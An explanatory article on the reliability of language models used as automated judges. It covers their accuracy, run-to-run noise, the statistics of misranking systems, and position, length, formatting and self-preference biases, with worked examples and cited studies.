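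The stronger judges were less biased. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32.0% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax releases. The newest, M2.7, was at the upper end of that range. The researchers also padded responses with harmless text to test for verbosity bias, which measured 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts after a swap (a correlation of −0.96), but this comes from a single test set. The study measured accuracy on responses and didn't rank systems, so a judge upgrade that didn't clearly improve accuracy could still have changed a leaderboard.

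### Harder questions and newer systems

Capability has made a much larger difference when the judge has to work out which answer is correct. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote both responses in each pair, one correct and one incorrect, so a judge could learn little from their style. As a judge, GPT-4o chose correctly on 50.9% of the pairs with a simple prompt and on 56.6% with a prompt that told it to write its own answer first. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did best with 80.9%. The models judged these pairs about as well as they solved the underlying problems.

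Tan and colleagues treat 50% as the score for random guessing, but they count a choice as wrong if it changes when the responses swap places. A judge that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, because it would have to be right in both orders. Seven of the ten judges fine-tuned for the task scored between 25% and 41%, which may reflect inconsistency or position bias more than a consistent preference for wrong answers.

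By November 2026, the best judges had nearly solved JudgeBench. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) reports 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning turned on. These scores are averaged over both response orders, which gives half credit for an inconsistent choice, so they are not strictly comparable with the original JudgeBench scores. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%. Whether a judge reasons first can matter more than its size. The small model Qwen3.5-4B rose from 65.6% without reasoning to 84.0% with it, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning.

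Supplying the answer helped a weak judge even more. Kev-4B, a small model that returns only a choice and a probability, scored 66.6% by itself and 88.0% when given a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6 for each question.

Current judges may be less accurate on current systems than they were in these results, because GPT-4o's mistakes from 2024 may be easier to spot than a newer model's. Tan and colleagues saw a sign of this when they built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. Claude scored 64.3% when judging GPT-4o's pairs, but only 44.8% when judging the pairs built from its own responses.

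Developers who fine-tune a small model as a judge may keep using it while the systems it judges improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, using three training methods for each, to produce nine judges. The training data were responses to olympiad-style mathematics problems, written by older systems that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. All nine judges did worse, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, on responses from newer systems that solved 42% to 50%.

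Some of that loss may occur only because stronger systems make subtler mistakes. But when Singh and colleagues compared judges trained on older and newer responses on the same newer material, the updated judges did better in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On the older systems' responses, the updated judges lost at most 3.3 points and sometimes gained. Judges also did worse on new questions than on new responses to questions from their training, by up to 10.2 points. Each pair of responses came from a single system, so the study shows how well a judge finds errors but not how it would rank several systems.

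A judge can still assess a new model that is well ahead of older ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method for predicting how new models will do on hard problems. A judge compares their correct solutions to easier problems with those of models from the previous six months. The predictions were no less accurate for new models that were further ahead of the strongest older model.

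However, the method failed when the new models worked differently. Judges from late 2024 badly underrated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models in early 2025. The average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, but with only five models, that reduction could be due to chance. On a leaderboard, this kind of error would rank the new reasoning models too low, no matter how many solutions the judge compared.

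### When a cheaper judge does as well

Larger models are generally more accurate judges, as *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found, but the most capable model is not always worth its price. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had models grade 200 proofs of olympiad problems against a correct solution. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on whether a proof passed in 87.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 84.0%. Failing every proof would have matched the experts in 71.5% of cases. The differences between the four models could be due to chance, but Opus cost about 100 times as much as GPT-OSS.

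The expensive models were still better at grading. Their scores had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.72 with the experts' scores, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap ones. This matters if an evaluator ranks systems by average score rather than by how many proofs pass. A third cheap model, Gemma-4-31B, was also clearly worse on the pass decision, at 79.5%. Grayzel attributes the cheap judges' success partly to having correct solutions to consult, since another team found that without solutions, the cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than leading models.

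In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three small judges also had checklists and reference solutions when they graded three leading models on 615 questions, and the choice of judge did not materially change the comparison. But a reference answer does not guarantee a correct ranking. Qwen3-14B had the computed answers to the solar cell questions and still reached a tau of only 0.73, while Opus ranked all six systems correctly.

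In other cases the cheaper judge agrees more closely with people. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, reports that DeepSeek V3.2 matched human grades better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6 did with every prompt tested, though on only 48 tasks. Haiku and Flash-Lite matched the Arena voters better than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 did.

Agreement with human votes is the right test if the aim is to predict those votes, but it can mislead if the aim is to find the correct response. Suppose voters pick the correct response in 70 of 100 pairs and a more attractive but wrong one in the other 30. A flawless judge agrees with them on 70 pairs. A weaker judge that shares their taste might agree with them on 65 of the pairs they got right and 20 of the pairs they got wrong. It would match the voters on 85 pairs but be correct on only 75, made up of the 65 and the 10 where it avoided the voters'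 mistake. Choosing the judge that agrees more with the votes would therefore mean choosing the weaker one. As Han and Kim acknowledge, Haiku's and Flash-Lite's closer match with the Arena votes doesn't show that they judged better than Opus and Sonnet.

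## Noise: when the same judge gives different verdicts

Even a judge that can identify the right answer may mark the same response differently on a second reading. A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random among likely tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how much those choices vary. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely token, but identical requests can still return different verdicts because of how providers run their models. Small changes in the wording of the judge's instructions or the responses can also change a verdict. The ranking also depends on which prompts the benchmark includes, because a different sample of prompts might favor another system.

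Repeating the same request averages out only the variation between repeats. Using more prompts reduces the effect of which prompts happened to be chosen, and using several wordings reduces the effect of any one wording.

### The chance of ranking two systems wrongly

Suppose system A is truly better than system B by Δ points, and a judge gives each system n independent scores with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n scores has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Both averages contribute to the difference between them, so its variance is 2σ²/n and its standard deviation is σ√2/√n. The judge ranks B first when this difference, which is Δ on average, happens to fall below zero. If the averages follow a normal distribution, then

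P(wrong order) = Φ(−Δ√n / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 1, 30 scores per system give Φ(−0.77), or about 22%. With 100 scores per system, the result is Φ(−1.41), or about 8%. Close systems quickly become expensive to separate: for a gap of 0.1, it takes 400 scores per system to reach the same 8%.

If the judge also has a fixed bias of 0.3 points against A, the average difference becomes 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and collecting more scores makes a wrong order more likely.

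| Scores per system | Wrong order, no preference | Wrong order, preference of 0.3 against A |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22% | 65% |
| 100 | 8% | 76% |
| 1,000 | under 0.001% | 99% |

With a preference of less than 0.2, it would only take more scores to reach the correct order, but above 0.2, every additional score makes the wrong order more certain. Adding prompts doesn't correct a judge's preference for particular systems in Anand's model either.

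### Fifty verdicts on the same pair

How often a judge contradicts itself depends heavily on the responses it is comparing. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict. The medians were only 4% and 6%, because each judge was almost perfectly consistent on many pairs but went against its majority more than 20% of the time on eight of them.

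Yagubyan then drew random subsets of the verdicts to see how many are needed for a stable majority. A single verdict matched the 50-verdict majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching a 95% match took 11 verdicts on average, but 50 were not enough for the 15 least consistent pairs.

The study is small, and both judges come from OpenAI. Yagubyan also chose pairs in which both responses were good, which makes contradictions more common. Some of the contradictions may not be random, because the order of the responses changed between trials. For example, a judge that always picked the first response would contradict itself about half the time. Yagubyan counts minority verdicts as incorrect, but a judge's majority can also be wrong, so the 11 verdicts only make the result repeatable.

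The same judges also scored each response 50 times on a ten-point scale. Scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two responses in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. With a gap of 0.2 and one score per response, the formula gives a 41% chance of ranking the pair in the wrong order, ignoring ties. Averaging 36 scores per response reduces this to 8%.

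### Why temperature zero is not enough

Setting the temperature to zero reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. The remaining variation probably comes from the provider's hardware. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds each sum, a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the model writes, and the rest of its answer may then differ too.

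Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested this explanation on their own server, using software designed to give the same results for any batch size. They sent identical requests to rank ten candidates. Two runs returned different rankings 1.3% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, and 10.8% of the time when it was handling eight other streams of requests. A busy server can therefore cause this much instability, although they don't claim that it explains the instability of commercial services.

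Judges differ greatly in how much noise remains at temperature zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at that setting, comparing ten systems' responses with those of a fixed reference model. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark of chatbot responses. Haiku's figure may be too low, since Ayyagari did nothing to prevent the provider from reusing stored answers, and Haiku's rate in a smaller pilot was 2.9%.

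These rates are not directly comparable with Yagubyan's. If a judge prefers A in nine runs and B in one, Yagubyan's measure is 10%. Ayyagari compares every pair of runs, and 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, which gives 20%.

Most of the changes in verdicts cancelled out in the rankings. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, the top system, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. When Sonnet 4.5 judged Arena-Hard, first place never changed, but the top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

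A higher temperature doesn't necessarily damage a ranking. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the rank correlation between the average scores and the intended levels stayed at about 0.88. Those levels were far apart, so the noise was unlikely to reorder them.

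### When there is almost nothing to rank

Zhu and Zhang's server test followed a preregistered audit with 52,988 attempted requests. They had planned to study whether a model can predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right. The study required a judge with repeatable verdicts, and theirs did not meet that requirement, so they never began it.

In the first test, the judge twice estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, far below the required 0.90. The sample was 31 groups of four solutions, much smaller than the number of requests suggests.

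The probabilities had barely moved, with a median change of 0.007. The rankings changed because the solutions were practically tied. In about 84% of the problems, all four solutions were correct or all four were wrong. In a typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by about three ten-billionths.

The test would have failed even with more sampling. Zhu and Zhang simulated a judge that gave up to 500 yes-or-no verdicts at each point. At 500 verdicts, which would have taken 748,000 calls, the median correlation rose to only 0.57, and none of the 500 simulations reached 0.90. Repeated verdicts can't establish an order between solutions that the judge rates as exactly equal. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their choice of problems created these ties, so the 0.40 result is little evidence about judges that compare clearly different responses.

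Their second test shows how much the apparent amount of noise depends on the measure. The judge ranked ten candidates in each answer, and the researchers repeated 100 of these requests a day later with identical text. Only 78 rankings were identical, short of the required 99. But the judge kept the same first choice in 95 of the 100 cases and put 98.6% of all pairs of candidates in the same order. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and swapping two neighbors reverses only one of those pairs but is enough to make two rankings different.

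In a follow-up, identical rankings were about as common between runs on the same day (80.5%) as between runs on different days (80.0%), so the day's delay did not cause the differences. Models from four providers showed similar instability, with 74% to 88% identical rankings. Averaging would reduce this instability. In another simulation, rankings that each combined five calls matched exactly 98% of the time. That simulation assumes the judge has a definite underlying order, which it doesn't have when candidates are tied.

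### More verdicts or more prompts

A benchmark's scores vary partly because systems do better on some prompts than on others, and judging the same responses again doesn't reduce that variation. In Yagubyan's scores, about 55% of the variance came from differences between questions and 45% from repeated scoring. If the variance is split evenly, with Δ = 0.2 and σ = 1 as before, scoring responses to 30 prompts once each gives a 22% chance of ranking two systems in the wrong order. Scoring each response ten times lowers the chance to 15%, and more repeats can't lower it below about 14%. Using the same 300 scores per system to score responses to 300 different prompts once each lowers it to 0.7%.

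Ayyagari compared the two sources of uncertainty on Arena-Hard by simulating new leaderboards. Each simulation drew 500 prompts at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and used one of the judge's ten runs for each prompt. The ten systems form nine pairs of neighbors on the leaderboard, and Ayyagari counted a pair as unresolved if the higher system stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the simulations.

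| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Unresolved pairs, only prompts vary | Unresolved pairs, only runs vary | Unresolved pairs, both vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Five to seven of the nine pairs would remain unresolved even if the judge always gave the same verdict on the same responses. The judge's noise leaves three or four pairs unresolved, but the choice of prompts would leave most of these unresolved anyway. There would be fewer unresolved pairs if the gaps between systems were wider.

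The systems also add noise, because a language model may answer the same question well once and badly the next time. In Ayyagari's study, each system answered each prompt only once, so this noise counts as part of the difference between prompts. Wang (2025) separated noise in the answers from differences between prompts in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, and found that collecting repeated answers often helps a great deal, provided the evaluator compares the systems question by question. The formula above treats the two systems' scores as independent, but both systems usually face the same questions and struggle with the same ones. Subtracting one score from the other on each question removes the effect of this shared difficulty.

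Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions. With one answer per question and no pairing, two typical models have to differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing lowers that to 8 points, and adding averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. The gain from averaging requires new answers from the systems, not new verdicts on the old answers.

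How much repetition can help also depends on the model. On another programming benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that the correlation between repeated results on the same task ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. Unlimited reruns would shrink the uncertainty in a model's average score by about 23% at a correlation of 0.59, but by less than 3% at 0.95.

### Wording and typing errors

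A judge may react to a particular phrase in its instructions the same way every time, so repeating the request does not remove the effect. Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning and collected 20 verdicts per pair under each version. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those majorities may have been narrow enough to change without the rewording, but Yorke's larger changes to the Arena-Hard instructions altered more outcomes than rerunning unchanged instructions did.

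Random errors in the text under evaluation can push verdicts in one direction. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied judges that detect social bias in text. They used 3,822 responses to questions such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, when the prompt said only that one of them was exhausted. The judge decided whether each response pointed to one of the two people, which counted as bias, or stayed neutral. The researchers then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and compared each judge's verdicts before and after.

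Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only two from biased to neutral. The errors raised the share of responses it judged biased by about six percentage points. Qwen3-8B also changed far more verdicts towards bias (112) than away from it (20). For GPT-5.4 the numbers were 30 and 24, a difference that could be due to chance.

Judging more text with the same kinds of errors would not correct Llama's estimate. Ryu and colleagues also tested a mixture of typing errors, informal spelling and missing punctuation, in four random placements. Each time, Llama changed between 253 and 288 verdicts towards bias and at most four in the other direction. They suggest that a judge must take in the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, whereas one legible fragment can be enough to point to a person. They did not have people check that the altered responses kept their meaning. If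 the effect holds for real writing, a fragile judge could rank a system that writes carelessly as more biased than one that writes cleanly.

### Repeatable and still biased

A judge with almost no noise can still be unreliable. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges and measured repeatability for 17 of them. Each of the 17 compared the same pairs three to five times in both orders, at temperature zero and with reasoning turned off or limited where possible. The table shows results for four of them on MT-Bench. Test–retest reliability is 1 if repeated verdicts always agree and about 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Position bias is how far the share of comparisons won by the first response is from one half.

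| Judge | Test–retest reliability | Verdicts changed by swapping the responses | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |

Qwen3-8B was the most repeatable of the 17 judges and had the strongest position bias of all 21. MiniMax-M2.7 changed its verdict after a swap almost as often, but it was the least repeatable judge and hardly favored either position overall, so many of its changes would probably have occurred without a swap.

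Qwen was also inaccurate on JudgeBench, despite its repeatability. Its test–retest reliability was 0.979, but its kappa with the correct answers was only 0.289, the third lowest of the 21 judges. Norman and colleagues recommend that evaluators who find a test–retest reliability above 0.95 also check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

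## Systematic bias and differing standards

Even a position bias as strong as Qwen3-8B's changes a ranking only if it helps some systems more than others.

Suppose a judge picks the better response in 70% of comparisons and the first response in the other 30%, regardless of quality. A benchmark compares each system with the same reference model and always shows the system's response first. A system that is better than the reference on 60 of 100 prompts wins 42 comparisons on quality and 30 on position, for a total of 72. A system that is better on 50 prompts wins 65. Both scores are too high, but the order is correct because the judge treats both systems the same way.

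Suppose the judge compares systems A and B directly and always sees B's response first. A is better on 60 of 100 prompts but wins only 42 comparisons, so B ranks higher.

Evaluators can balance the order of the responses, but they have much less control over length, formatting and authorship, because these come with each system's responses. A judge that favors long answers will rate a wordy system too highly on prompt after prompt.

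### Order, length and formatting

A language model reads the two responses as one sequence of text, so their order can influence its verdict. The usual way to detect and correct for this is to show each pair in both orders. In the direct comparison, A wins 72 times when its responses come first and 42 times when they come second, an average of 57. That puts A back in front, but with a lead of 14 wins instead of the true 20, which random noise can hide more easily.

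Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found a position bias of at most 0.04, where 0 means no bias. Norman and colleagues found a much higher figure for Qwen3-8B, which suggests that some small models still have a strong position bias.

Longer answers often contain more useful detail, but a judge that relies on length as a sign of quality will also reward padding. When judges compared responses with expanded versions of themselves, Soumik found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). A wordy system would therefore tend to do better with Gemini as the judge than with Claude, even if both judges were equally good at spotting mistakes.

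Soumik also compared complete responses with truncated ones. All five judges chose the complete response 88% to 100% of the time, which Soumik takes as evidence that the judges respond to more than length. This is convincing for Claude, which chose the complete response even though it generally prefers shorter ones. The evidence is weaker for Llama and Gemini, because a preference for longer text would produce the same result.

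An evaluator can correct for length by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model. The model then works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing:

log-odds that A beats B = log(a / b) + c × (length of A's response − length of B's response)

Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, and A's responses are 200 words longer. In other comparisons, each extra 100 words adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning. A's log-odds of beating B are 0.41, and its extra length contributes 0.60. At equal length, A's log-odds would be −0.19, a win rate of 45%, so B would rank higher.

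This correction treats all the credit for length as undeserved. If A's extra 200 words contain steps the reader needs, the correction penalizes A for including them.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. The judges mostly preferred Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type, to plain prose, and the style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. The effect on a real leaderboard is probably smaller if most of the competing systems already use Markdown, because their responses then differ little in formatting.

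Formatting can also reverse a verdict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases. In separate tests, changes in length reversed 36.6% of its verdicts. This may still be consistent with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o is nearly neutral about length, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out. If extra text wins a response 18 verdicts and loses it another 18, 36 verdicts have changed but the net preference is zero. Some of the reversals may also be noise.

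Soumik tried nine ways of reducing these biases. The largest gains in agreement were 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro could be due to chance. The highest agreement in any setup was 71.0% (kappa 0.549), so much disagreement remained after the corrections.

### When a judge prefers its own answers

Google's guidance on auditing LLM judges covers biases related to order, length and formatting. It also covers a bias toward related models, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Judges may give higher scores to responses from these models, the most closely related of which is the judge itself.

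In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. For example, if voters picked a model's responses in 40% of battles, the model would pick them in 68%. But this gap doesn't show who is right. The judge may favor its own style, or it may correctly pick an answer whose correctness the voters missed. If most voters already liked the judge's responses, a decisive judge would also pick them more often than the voters do. The provider preferences that Han and Kim reported are ambiguous in the same way.

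One possible cause of self-preference is that models recognize their own writing. In 2024, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* reported that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from text by other models and people with some accuracy. It also found that, among fine-tuned models, those better at recognizing their own text preferred it more strongly.

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* tested the idea by disguising the text. Replacing a few words weakened self-preference, but the preference recovered when the researchers removed differences in style more thoroughly. Recognizable wording is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. A judge may still agree with the content of its own answer, including its mistakes.

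A judge can also bias a ranking that doesn't include it. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favor student models related to them. A student model learns from data that another model generated, so it can pick up that model's habits even if it has a different name. Li et al. consider this bias harder to detect than previously known biases. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) warns that self-preference can hold back model development, especially where models help improve themselves.

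### Telling favoritism from good judgment

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined this using mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming exercises, all of which have answers that can be checked. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a response counted as preferred if it won twice, or won once and tied once.

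Models that were better at the tasks also preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. To check whether this preference was justified, Chen and colleagues looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. On the knowledge questions, it did so 73% of the time.

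These results are compatible because a strong model's own answer is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 960 of 1,000 pairs. It picks its own answer in 950 of those and in 34 of the other 40. Of its 984 choices in its own favor, 97% are right, but when its own answer is wrong, it still picks it 85% of the time. A judge that always chose its own answer without reading either answer would be right 96% of the time. A high share of correct choices in its own favor shows that a model answers well, which doesn't establish that it judges well.

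Even the 86% doesn't prove that Qwen favors itself, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize a correct solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer, while keeping the question and the better answer the same. For example, if a judge picks its own wrong answer 60% of the time and another model's wrong answer 52% of the time, only the extra 8 points can be self-preference.

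One study repeated the experiments of four earlier ones, including Chen and colleagues', with 16 models and nine data sets. On average, poor judging accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no preference for its own answers or favored the replacement answer, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant.

The remaining preference was smaller for some judges than for others. The table shows results for six sizes of Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval's open-ended requests. The last column shows the part of the middle column's value that disappears when another model's inferior response replaces the judge's own.

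| Judge | Chance of picking its own inferior response | Excess over another model's inferior response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge picked its own inferior response about half the time, no better than chance, and picked another model's inferior response about as often. The largest judge picked its own inferior response less than half as often as the smallest did, but more than half of that error rate was due to the response being its own.

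That excess may still include things other than favoritism. On AlpacaEval, a majority of three LLMs decided which response was inferior, regardless of the size of the gap. The larger Qwen's losing responses may have been almost as good as the winners, while the replacements were clearly worse. On questions with a single correct answer, the replacement only had to be wrong, so its mistake could differ from the judge's. A judge with high confidence in its own wrong answer would choose that answer over the correct one more often than it would choose a different wrong answer, even if it didn't recognize the response as its own.

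The two studies also differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces the excess. Perhaps reasoning mainly helps a judge find errors in any answer, including its own.

### Comparing responses of equal quality

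Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so researchers need another way to hold quality constant. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's responses, and three trained people rated each of the 5,364 responses on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

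judge's score = judge's severity + b × human score + self-bias + family bias + remainder

Here b measures how strongly the judge's scores follow the human ones. Self-bias applies only to the judge's own responses, and family bias only to responses from related models. In the researchers' example, b is 0.8, self-bias is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two responses at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the one from another model and 0.65 to its own.

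The regression showed positive self-bias for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet had almost none, and Llama 3 8B scored its own responses too low. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favored other models from their own families.

This method depends on accurate human ratings of quality. The three raters agreed completely in 81% of cases, but their average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree only by chance. Spiliopoulou and colleagues attribute the low value partly to most ratings falling in the same few categories. If GPT-4o's responses have a real advantage that is reflected in its own scores but not in the human ratings, the regression counts that advantage as self-bias.

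Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoided most of the human work by using two other models to measure quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the responses of 20 models to 100 questions on a ten-point scale. Two responses to a question counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

Each judge then chose between its own response and an equally good one. The researchers subtracted a baseline, calculated from comparisons that left out the judge's own responses, to remove the effects of its general style preferences. They also checked that each judge could pick the better response in at least 80% of pairs with a gap of 2.5 points or more, because a judge that guessed would have looked fair.

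The weak point is the definition of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by an average of 0.54 points when they scored the same response, more than twice the gap allowed between "equal" responses. Averaging the two scores makes them more reliable, but some of the "equal" pairs were probably unequal. Three human experts also grouped 1,000 responses by quality, all chosen to be hard to separate, and their groupings matched the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs.

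### Are stronger judges more biased?

Yang, Hu and colleagues found that more capable models often had no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes had more. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were usually better judges, but were more likely to choose their own answers when those answers were wrong. Whether greater capability makes a model a better judge therefore depends on which errors one counts.

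The table compares the strong judge from the earlier example with a hypothetical weak judge that always guesses. Each judges 1,000 pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model, and exactly one answer in each pair is correct.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which its own answer is correct | 600 | 960 |
| Undeserved wins it gives itself | 200 of 400 | 34 of 40 |
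| Deserved wins it denies itself | 300 of 600 | 10 of 960 |
| Net change in its own wins | −100 | +24 |

The strong judge picks its own wrong answer 85% of the time and the weak judge only 50%, so the strong judge looks more biased on Chen and colleagues' measure. But the weak judge gives itself almost six times as many undeserved wins, because it has many more wrong answers. It still gets fewer wins than it deserves, since it loses even more deserved wins by guessing. The weak judge would show no self-preference in the test with replaced answers, because it would pick another model's wrong answers as often as its own.

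The strong judge also answers only the hardest questions wrong, and mistakes on those are hard for any judge to see. That alone could raise the rate at which it picks its own wrong answers, so Chen and colleagues' trend doesn't establish that strong models favor themselves more. The controlled comparisons are better evidence, but they don't show a general rule either. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found self-bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models in their study. In Roytburg and colleagues' AlpacaEval results, Gemma-2-9B had an excess of 22.9 points, almost twice that of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B.

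The evidence supports only the claim that a stronger judge won't necessarily treat its own responses fairly. For a ranking, the simplest precaution is to use a judge from outside the model families being ranked. Preference leakage makes this harder, because a system from another company may have learned from the judge's output.

### Different standards

Judges can also disagree consistently without favoring their own work. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had language models trained to have different characters score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Most of the difference in scores therefore seems to come from each character's standards for a good story.

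Two judges can agree about every quality of two responses and still rank them differently. In a hypothetical example, both judges give response X a 9 for accuracy and a 5 for clarity, and response Y a 6 for accuracy and a 9 for clarity. Judge 1 weights accuracy at 70% and clarity at 30%, while Judge 2 weights them at 40% and 60%, so Judge 1 ranks X first and Judge 2 ranks Y first.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Judge 1's overall score | Judge 2's overall score |
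|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Y | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7.8 |

Judge 1 prefers X and Judge 2 prefers Y. A judge would put X first if it gave accuracy a weight of more than 4/7 (about 57%). Neither judge has overlooked a mistake, and more verdicts would only confirm the disagreement.

Whether either judge is biased depends on what the evaluator wanted. If the instructions give accuracy a weight of 70%, Judge 2 departs from that standard, and its preference for Y is a systematic bias. If the instructions only ask which response is better, both judges have given a reasonable answer to a vague question. For example, a doctor checking information about a drug may want X, while a teacher who needs a readable introduction may want Y.

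Averaging the judges' scores gives X 7.20 and Y 7.35, the same scores as giving accuracy a weight of 55%. Neither judge used that weight, and the evaluator may not want it. The evaluator still has to choose the weights or publish separate rankings for different purposes.

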